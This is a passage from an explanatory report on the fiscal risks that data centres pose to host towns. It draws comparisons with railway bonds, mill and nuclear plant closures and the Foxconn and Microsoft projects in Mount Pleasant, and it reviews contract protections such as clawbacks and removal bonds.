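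Quincy's debt peaked at $1.92 million in 1881, and the city defaulted on some of its bonds. Hull recounts that the state let the city raise its property tax from $1.03 to $1.93 per $100 of assessed value to restore its credit. The first railway line may well have been worth its cost to Quincy, but residents were also paying for later lines with much weaker prospects.

### Could property tax have repaid the cost?

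Officials who backed railways expected higher land values to bring in more tax. Heckelman and Wallis tested this in *Railroads and Property Taxes*, using census records from 1850 to 1910. They found that, at typical tax rates, the extra tax from higher property values could repay much of the construction cost, and possibly all of it.

A small rise in land values over a large area can generate enough tax to pay the interest on a railway's construction debt. Using illustrative figures, suppose a mile of railway costs $20,000 and a government borrows the money at 6%, so the interest is $1,200 a year. Land within ten miles of that mile of track, on both sides, covers 12,800 acres. If its value rises by a little over $9 an acre and the annual tax rate is 1%, the extra tax pays the interest.

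A single town was in a weaker position than this calculation suggests, because much of the land that gained value lay outside its boundaries. The result is also an average, and a line that was never finished could raise land values for a few years and then leave only the debt. Heckelman and Wallis found that the gain from additional track shrank as a state's network grew, then rose again once the network was very large. They suggest this is why states tended to support the first lines while counties and cities kept supporting later ones.

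### Defaults and the limits that followed

A financial panic in 1873 exposed the weaker projects, and as much as 20% of American municipal debt fell into default in the years that followed (Buccola and Buccola, 2020, *The Municipal Bond Cases Revisited*). Much of the defaulted debt was in railway bonds from the 1850s and 1860s. Hundreds of towns and counties repudiated their bonds, arguing that officials had broken the law by issuing them.

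Buccola and Buccola read every Supreme Court decision on the validity of such bonds from 1859 to 1899. The Court ruled for the town or county in 57 of 172 cases, or a third, although many historians had described it as reliably siding with eastern investors. Investors could trust the facts printed on a bond, such as a statement that voters had approved it, but they had to check for themselves whether state law allowed it. President Ulysses Grant threatened to send troops to enforce taxes that would pay the creditors.

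States then rewrote their constitutions to bar governments from lending their credit to private companies, owning shares in them or giving them money, according to the Mercatus Center's *Corporate Welfare*. A large majority of states had some such limit by 1900. Courts also developed a rule that governments could spend tax money only for a public purpose (Pinsky, *State Constitutional Limitations on Public Industrial Financing*, 1963).

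Debt limits seem to have worked better than tax limits. *Detroit* (Dove, 2020) reviews research in which strict debt limits generally lowered governments' borrowing costs. Tax limits often led local governments to raise money in other ways, and places with them were more likely to default.

Competition for private investment continued after these reforms. In 1936 Mississippi began letting towns issue bonds to build factories, and today's data centre deals rely mainly on tax exemptions and abatements. An abatement is safer for a town than a railway bond in one respect, because it costs nothing if the data centre never opens, whereas Cedar County's taxpayers owed money for a railway they never got. A town takes on some of that risk when it borrows to build a water main or a road for a project before the company has committed to it.

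### What the comparison with the 1880s leaves out

In a letter attached to the Virginia Department of Taxation's 2026 filing, the Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP) says infrastructure investment in the United States and Virginia is at its highest share of gross domestic product since the railway boom of the 1880s. VEDP gives no figures for this comparison, but the scale is plausible given the $80 billion that data centre companies reported investing in Virginia in two years.

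The comparison measures spending, not local benefit. Most data centre spending goes on equipment that operators buy from elsewhere and replace every few years. Some railway spending also left the area, to pay for rails and locomotives, but the track stayed useful for decades, often after the company that laid it had gone bankrupt.

The larger difference is that being nearby matters much less for using a data centre than for using a railway. In 1881, a farmer near Abilene could ship cotton by train much more cheaply than a farmer 50 miles from any railway could ship it. An accountant in Abilene today gets much the same cloud service from servers in Dallas or Virginia as from servers across town. In the market access formula, distance adds almost nothing to the cost of moving data, so a new data centre improves access to computing by about the same amount everywhere. Some businesses do need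 servers nearby, such as financial traders who need responses within a fraction of a millisecond, but few small towns have businesses like that.

Data centres may benefit the country by far more than their owners earn, as railways did, but the town that hosts one gets no special share of that benefit. A town can turn down a data centre and keep its internet connection, whereas one that refused to help pay for a railway risked being bypassed, as Buffalo Gap was. Nineteenth-century towns therefore had a better economic reason to offer subsidies, although many paid too much.

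A successful railway raised the value of thousands of farms and shops, which spread the tax base over many owners. A data centre adds a very large amount of taxable property with a single owner, and house prices in host counties rise by only a few per cent. Tax from one owner is simpler to collect, but it makes a town's budget depend on that company's decisions.

In 1875 the Supreme Court rejected bonds that Topeka, Kansas, had issued to help a company that made iron bridges, because helping the company was not a public purpose. The court accepted bonds for railways on the ground that they served the public as roads did. For a town, a data centre is more like the bridge factory than a railway, since residents gain from its taxes and jobs but do not need it nearby to use its services.

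### Power lines, fibre and water

The strongest case that data centres could bring railway-like benefits rests on the infrastructure that companies and utilities build around them. Caldwell argues in *From Railroads to AI* (2026) that the power stations, transmission lines and fibre that serve AI will later serve factories too. She points to the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Many investors lost heavily, but the spare cables later carried broadband and video.

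Caldwell, who advises companies on where to build, also warns that data centres can take power, land and skilled workers that factories need. Her article gives historical examples but no measurements of what local firms gained. She cites a federal projection that the country will need about 100 gigawatts of new peak generating capacity by 2030, with data centres responsible for about half the growth. The new capacity will leave more power for other employers only if utilities build more than data centres use.

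If a utility builds a 300-megawatt substation for a data centre that takes 280 megawatts, the remaining 20 could supply many small businesses, but not a battery plant like Panasonic's in De Soto, which needs 110 to 170 megawatts. If the data centre instead took 280 megawatts from an existing substation, the town would have less spare capacity for a factory than before. The benefit also depends on where the equipment is, because a line that strengthens the regional grid can help many customers, while a private connection from the grid to the data centre helps only its owner.

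Watten and colleagues found a small fall in average household electricity prices, which suggests that other customers benefited from sharing the cost of the grid, at least while supply kept up with demand. This evidence is indirect, and it does not show whether a factory moved to a town because a data centre had brought better power lines.

Fibre is easier to share, because one cable can carry far more data than most towns need. But local firms benefit only if the owner sells access at a reasonable price, and a town that already has fast internet gains little from another cable. A water recycling plant like the one Quincy, Washington, planned would mainly relieve a shortage that data centres had helped to cause, so the town would gain only from capacity beyond what the data centres need.

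A council can ask the company, as a condition of approval, to pay for a larger water main than the data centre needs, or to leave space in its cable ducts for a local internet provider. Spare electricity is harder to secure, because the utility and its regulators usually decide who gets it.

Like railways, long-distance power lines can also cross the land of people they don't serve. In Minnesota in the 1970s, farmers objected to a high-voltage line that crossed their land to supply customers elsewhere. Zweifel-Keegan describes how some of them, who called themselves "bolt weevils", shot out thousands of insulators and toppled whole towers. A farmer cannot connect to a transmission line, whereas a village on a railway could at least campaign for a station.

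## When the main employer or taxpayer leaves

A town that loses its main factory or data centre may not find another company to replace it. When a nineteenth-century railway company went bankrupt, by contrast, another company usually took over the track and kept running trains.

When a factory closes, the first loss is wages. If a mill pays 1,500 people $50,000 a year each, its closure removes $75 million a year from local households. Shops and builders then lose customers, some families leave and house prices fall. The local government loses the mill's own taxes and collects less from residents and other businesses. If a data centre with 50 workers earning $100,000 each closes, households lose only $5 million a year in wages, but the local government may lose more than that in property tax. Most residents would keep their jobs but face higher tax bills or worse services.

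A simple formula gives the size of the tax increase. If one taxpayer provides a share *s* of a town's revenue and the town keeps spending the same amount, everyone else's rate changes as follows:

new rate = old rate ÷ (1 − *s*)

| Place | Who pays | Share of local revenue | Increase for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay, Maine | The paper mill, before it closed | 22% | 28% |
| Morrow County, Oregon | Amazon | About a third | About 50% |
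| Loudoun County, Virginia | All data centres | 40% of the general fund | 67% |
| Quincy, Washington | All data centres | About 75% of property tax | 300% |

If a company that provides a large share of tax revenue leaves, other taxpayers must pay more to replace it, and the increase they face grows much faster than the company's share. Loudoun County has many data centre owners, who are unlikely to leave together, while Morrow County depends on a single company.

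### Youngstown

On 19 September 1977, Youngstown Sheet and Tube announced that it would close most of its Campbell Works, just outside Youngstown, Ohio. About 5,000 people lost their jobs. US Steel and other companies closed most of the area's remaining mills over the next few years, and total job losses in steel and related businesses are usually estimated at about 50,000.

Ohio cities tax wages, so the layoffs reduced Youngstown's revenue directly. Then people moved away, and the population fell from about 140,000 in 1970 to about 60,000 in 2020. The city still had to maintain streets and water pipes built for a much larger population. The mill closures did not cause all of the decline. Youngstown had already lost about 30,000 people between 1930 and 1970, many of them to the suburbs.

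Local churches tried to buy the Campbell Works and run it with its workers, but the federal government refused to guarantee the loans. Workers at US Steel's mills went to court, arguing that managers had promised to keep the mills open as long as they made a profit. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1980, finding that the mills were not profitable by the company's own measure and that the community had no legal right to keep them. Youngstown had depended on the steel companies for decades without a contract that required them to stay or to pay for leaving.

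### Places and people after the rise of Chinese imports

Youngstown is an extreme case. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied factory job losses across the United States, using the growth of imports from China. They assigned each commuting zone a share of each industry's import growth equal to the zone's share of that industry's workers. If furniture imports grew by $1 billion, a zone with 2% of the country's furniture workers would face $20 million of extra competition, or $400 per worker if it had 50,000 workers in all.

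*The China Syndrome*, a 2013 study, found that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of a product, such as furniture, which would help local factories. To separate out this effect, the study used China's sales to other rich countries to predict each industry's import growth.

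The losses also affected public budgets. Feler and Senses found that import competition reduced house prices and business activity, then property and sales tax revenue, and finally the services that local governments provided. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022) re-examined that study in *A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"* and found that the results generally held up when they changed how they built the sample.

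In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019 to find out who recovered. They found that after 2010, the places hit by imports gained more jobs in other industries than they had lost in factories. The new jobs were mostly in relatively low-paid services, such as shops, restaurants, schools and medical care, and went mainly to young adults and immigrants starting their first American jobs.

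On average, the original factory workers did not recover. They were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or take lower-paid jobs, and less likely to move to another area. Total employment in a town can therefore return to its old level while many of the people who lost their jobs never earn as much again. A data centre's 50 or 100 jobs could help only a few of them.

### When a nuclear power station closes

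Nuclear power stations are a closer guide to what a town would lose if its data centre closed. They are extremely expensive, employ several hundred people and often pay much of the local property tax.

The station at Zion, Illinois, opened in 1973. In 1998 its owner, Commonwealth Edison, announced that it would close the station permanently, eliminating about 800 jobs. The station had made up about half of the city's tax base, and its annual tax bill fell from roughly $19 million to less than $2 million. City officials have said that the tax rate on other property more than doubled, which is close to what the formula predicts when a city loses half its base.

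Other towns cut services. Vernon, Vermont, which has about 2,200 people, abolished its police department in 2014, the year its nuclear station closed, and paid the county sheriff for patrols instead. In Wiscasset, Maine, the Maine Yankee station paid around 90% of the property tax before it closed in 1997. To keep the same budget, the other taxpayers would have had to pay about ten times as much.

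State school aid should rise when a tax base shrinks, which offsets part of the loss. But the extra aid may arrive a year or more late, and it doesn't cover other local services, such as policing.

A closed reactor also leaves a site that is unusually hard to reuse. Contractors have demolished the Zion station, but more than 1,000 tonnes of its spent fuel are still there because the federal government has never opened a permanent store for it. A data centre leaves nothing comparable, so a town that lost one would probably wait less time for a new owner than Zion. The town's revenue might fall faster, though, because a company can remove servers much more quickly than it can dismantle a reactor.

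### What could shrink the tax on a data centre

Nobody has yet measured how closing a large data centre affects its host town. Several people interviewed for *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' guide for local governments, knew of no data centre that had shut down. That is a little reassuring, but most very large data centres are too new for their owners to have had much reason to close them.

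In December 2022, Twitter began emptying a data centre it rented in Sacramento, California, and moved hundreds of racks of servers out within days. The building's owner could let the space again, but a county that taxes equipment would have lost the servers from its tax roll at once.

An owner can also cut its tax bill without closing a data centre by waiting longer to replace servers, as companies in Prince William County have begun to do. If an owner stopped replacing them altogether, the county's tax receipts would fall several years before the last technician left.

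An owner may also appeal against the assessment, arguing that a building designed for one purpose would sell for far less than it cost to build. Suppose the owner of a $1 billion data centre persuades a court that it is worth $700 million, and the tax rate is 1%. The local governments lose $3 million a year from then on. If the case took three years, they may also have to refund $9 million that they have already spent. An agreement in DeKalb, Illinois, explicitly preserves the developer's right to protest any tax, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

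A fall in demand for AI computing could affect many towns at once. The American Planning Association warns that a collapse in AI investment could leave communities with vacant buildings. It adds that owners might abandon data centres after a natural disaster or if they can no longer insure them. There is little sign of a collapse so far, and construction is still booming. But even if demand keeps growing, a particular site could lose business, for example because newer chips need more cooling than its building can provide.

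Remote AI campuses are probably at greater risk of closure than the cluster in Northern Virginia. Training an AI model can take weeks, so it does not have to happen near the model's users, and a company could move it to wherever power is cheapest. Many data centres in Loudoun County, which is part of the Northern Virginia cluster, serve customers who need quick responses or direct connections to nearby networks.

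### Cancelled and unfinished projects

For now, a town is much more likely to lose a data centre before it opens than afterwards. Bahar and Wright found 52 projects that companies had announced and then cancelled. Jay lost its tenant in June. In April 2025, Microsoft slowed or paused $1 billion of planned data centres in Licking County, Ohio. That October, it dropped a project in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected.

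Officials in DeForest, a suburb of Madison, turned down a $12 billion data centre project in 2026, even though its developer had offered wider protections than any developer before it (Kertscher, 2026, *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project*).

A town that has not yet spent anything loses only expected income when a project falls through. But in September the council of Festus, Missouri, approved a $54 million budget for 2027 with a surplus that depends on a data centre going ahead, according to Carbery's *Rosy budget contingent on data center development*. The developers have agreed to pay the city $3 million a year for five years and $5 million a year for the next five, but only if they receive a tax abatement. It would be safer for the city to leave this money out of its budget until the first payment arrives.

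If a company left a campus half-built, a county that had budgeted for finished buildings would get only a small part of the revenue it expected, and might already have paid for the roads and water mains. In Prince William County, the average shell is worth about a quarter as much per square foot as a building with its power and cooling equipment installed.

### What keeps a site valuable

The strongest reason to expect a new owner is the power connection. A large connection can take years to obtain, so a company that needs electricity soon may pay well for a site that already has one. In Denton, Texas, Core Scientific has been converting a bitcoin-mining site to house AI servers, which bring in more revenue from the same power supply. Constellation closed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 2019, then agreed in 2024 to restart it and sell the electricity to Microsoft.

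The Virginia Economic Development Partnership notes in the Virginia Department of Taxation filing that the high cost of building a data centre also gives its owner an incentive to keep using it. Even after a bankruptcy, a buyer who paid half the construction cost could afford to charge lower rents than its competitors.

This argument works well when one company fails while the industry is still growing, but not if demand falls everywhere, because many similar sites would come up for sale together. A utility may also give unused power capacity to another customer. A low sale price makes it easier to find a buyer, but the buyer can then use that price to argue for a lower assessment, so the town might get back a working data centre that pays much less tax.

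### Foxconn in Mount Pleasant

In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a village of about 27,000 people south of Milwaukee, one giant project fell far short of its promises and another took over most of the land. In 2017 the Taiwanese electronics company Foxconn agreed to build a factory there for liquid-crystal display panels, promising $10 billion of investment and 13,000 jobs. The state offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits, about $219,000 per job, and local incentives brought the total to more than $4 billion, according to FOX6's *Foxconn deal with Wisconsin lowers tax breaks to $80 million*.

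The village first had to assemble the site, paying just over $152 million for 132 properties and another $7.9 million in relocation costs, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. The village threatened some homeowners with compulsory purchase for road improvements that officials later changed or dropped, in some cases before the homes were demolished.

To pay for land, roads and pipes, Mount Pleasant created a tax increment financing district. In such a district, local governments keep receiving tax on the land's original value, but tax on any increase goes towards the project's costs until the district closes. The village and Racine County's debt for the district peaked at $350 million in 2018, according to the *Annual Tax Incremental District Report* (2025) by Ehlers, the village's financial advisers. That was about 15 times the village's annual budget, which Fortune (2022) put at $23 million.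 Fortune also reported that the district allowed the village to borrow $911 million, which is much more than the village and county borrowed.

Foxconn put up several buildings, including a factory of nearly a million square feet, but never built the display panel plant it had promised. At the end of 2024 it had invested $717 million and had 1,242 jobs that qualified for tax credits, according to the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation's *WEDC, Foxconn announce additional $569 million investment in Racine County* (2025). That was less than a tenth of the jobs it had promised.

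The state lost little because it paid only for results. It refused to grant credits under the original contract when Foxconn missed its hiring targets, PBS Wisconsin reported. In 2021 the state and Foxconn replaced that contract with one worth up to $80 million for 1,454 jobs, or about $55,000 per job. The new contract requires an outside accounting firm to check Foxconn's figures. For 2020, officials rejected 24 of the investments Foxconn reported and left out the wages of 69 employees who had also worked in other states, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2022).

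The village had spent its money before the jobs arrived, so it needed a different kind of protection. According to Racine County, Foxconn advanced $60 million for land, agreed to special charges to cover the county's land costs, gave the village and county a mortgage on its property and provided a further $135 million guarantee. It also promised that its campus would be worth at least $1.4 billion for tax purposes from 2023 to 2047, whatever it built there.

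Foxconn's campus was worth only about $594 million at the start of 2023, a shortfall of $806 million. At that year's tax rate of $17.73 per $1,000, Foxconn owed another $14.3 million on the shortfall. It paid that in 2024 and a further $15 million in 2025, according to *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025* (Conquest-Ware, 2026).

Figures from Ehlers show that Foxconn's part of the district brought in about $30.5 million in 2024 from ordinary property tax, the make-up payment and the special charges, more than the $19.2 million in debt payments for the whole district. The guarantee held even when the district's estimate of Foxconn's taxable value fell by 30% over the following year, from $589 million to $410 million. Taxpayers avoided the losses many people had expected, but the contract did not help people who had hoped for one of the 13,000 jobs or had already lost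 their homes.

### Microsoft takes over the land

In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy 315 acres that the village of Mount Pleasant had set aside for Foxconn, for just over $50 million. It later bought more land, bringing its total to 1,346 acres, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Microsoft paused part of the construction in early 2025, then announced another $4 billion of investment that September. By June 2026 the first data centre was complete and the village had approved up to 15, according to Lehr (2026) in *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*.

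More than 550 people now work on the data centre campus, according to the Village of Mount Pleasant's *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive*. With Foxconn's 1,242 jobs, the total is roughly 1,800, about one-seventh of the number of jobs Foxconn promised.

The tax revenue is much closer to the original plan. Ehlers projects that the district will collect $39.2 million a year from 2027, with 71% coming from the areas where Microsoft owns most of the land. The district could then close in 2039, eight years early, not counting Microsoft's second data centre. Until the district closes, most of the new tax pays for its costs instead of going to the schools and the village's ordinary budget.

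Foxconn also benefits from Microsoft's arrival. It recovered its $60 million advance in 2023, when Microsoft bought the land. Its make-up payments end once the value of the two companies' areas reaches $2 billion, which Ehlers expects to happen in time for 2027. Under the projection, the district then refunds all $44.8 million of the make-up payments and all $91.9 million of the special charges by 2038. If that happens, Foxconn's guarantee will have worked like an interest-free loan to the village, repaid mostly with tax from the data centres.

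Mount Pleasant's finances now depend heavily on Microsoft. The projection assumes that property values will not fall before 2049, although Foxconn's campus lost 30% of its value in a single year. It also assumes that the village and county will pay off their remaining debt in 2033 with about $180 million, much of which the district has yet to save. Microsoft has guaranteed $1.4 billion of additional taxable value by 2028. At the projection's tax rate, that would bring in about $22 million a year, compared with debt payments of just under $15 million in 2027.

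Wisconsin does not tax servers, so delays in replacing them would not directly reduce tax revenue. But estimates of the buildings' future value are already changing. In October 2026 Microsoft reduced one planned expansion from nine buildings to seven while increasing its total floor area. Planners cut the expected taxable value from around $10 million an acre to $7.7 million, as Casey (2026) reports in *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*. The village called the new figure more cautious and said the revenue would still far exceed the cost of services.

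Foxconn's next expansion in Mount Pleasant, which is supposed to more than double its jobs there to 2,616, is a response to demand for data infrastructure. A fall in AI spending could therefore hurt the village's largest taxpayer and one of its main employers at the same time.

In September Microsoft gave up an incentive of up to $5 million a year. The village will get $4.9 million of it and plans to use the money to lower property taxes and to pay for roads and vehicles without borrowing.

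### Contract terms that protect a town

Wisconsin had nothing to recover from Foxconn because it paid the company only after it had met its targets, as Caldwell County does with Google. A town that has to borrow to build roads first can't wait for results, but it can ask the company for a minimum payment like Foxconn's. The payment should be high enough to cover the debt and continue until the debt is repaid.

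A clawback requires a company to return incentives if it breaks its promises. General Motors received more than $60 million in Ohio tax credits for its car plant at Lordstown, near Youngstown, and agreed to keep operating there into the late 2020s, but it closed the plant in 2019. The state ordered GM to repay $28 million and spend $12 million on local programmes, so the company kept a large part of the benefit.

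An agreement in Marysville, Ohio, exempts new data centre buildings from property tax for 15 years. If the owner stops operations for more than a year, the city can recover up to all of the exempted tax for that year and the two before it. Suppose the exemption is worth $5 million a year and the data centre closes after ten years. The company has saved $50 million, and the city can recover at most $15 million. A lien on the property secures the claim, which gives the city a better chance of being paid if the company is insolvent.

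The agreement also lets the developer transfer its obligations to certain other companies without the city's approval, and releases it from liability once it gives notice. Companies often own each data centre through a separate subsidiary, which may have no other assets. A parent company guarantee prevents the parent from leaving the debt with an empty subsidiary. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, the developers secured their $20 million of community payments with a letter of credit, so a bank has to pay if they don't.

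A reserve fund protects a town even if the company owes it nothing. A town that receives $10 million a year from a data centre and saves a fifth of it will have $20 million after ten years, before interest. That could replace half the lost revenue for four years while the council looks for a new owner or cuts spending gradually. Mount Pleasant has a stricter rule. Its district must hold three years of payments on the village's debt before it can refund Foxconn's remaining special charges or its make-up payments.

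A removal bond protects the town if the owner abandons an empty data centre. The owner buys a guarantee from an insurer, which pays for demolition and cleanup if the owner does not. The bond has to reflect the cost at the time of closure, so the council should review the amount every few years. St. Louis requires a decommissioning plan once a site has been vacant for more than a year, but the plan may be of little use by then if no money has been set aside for it. One local official advised others to approve the removal plan at the same time as the data centre, while the developer still needs the town's permission.
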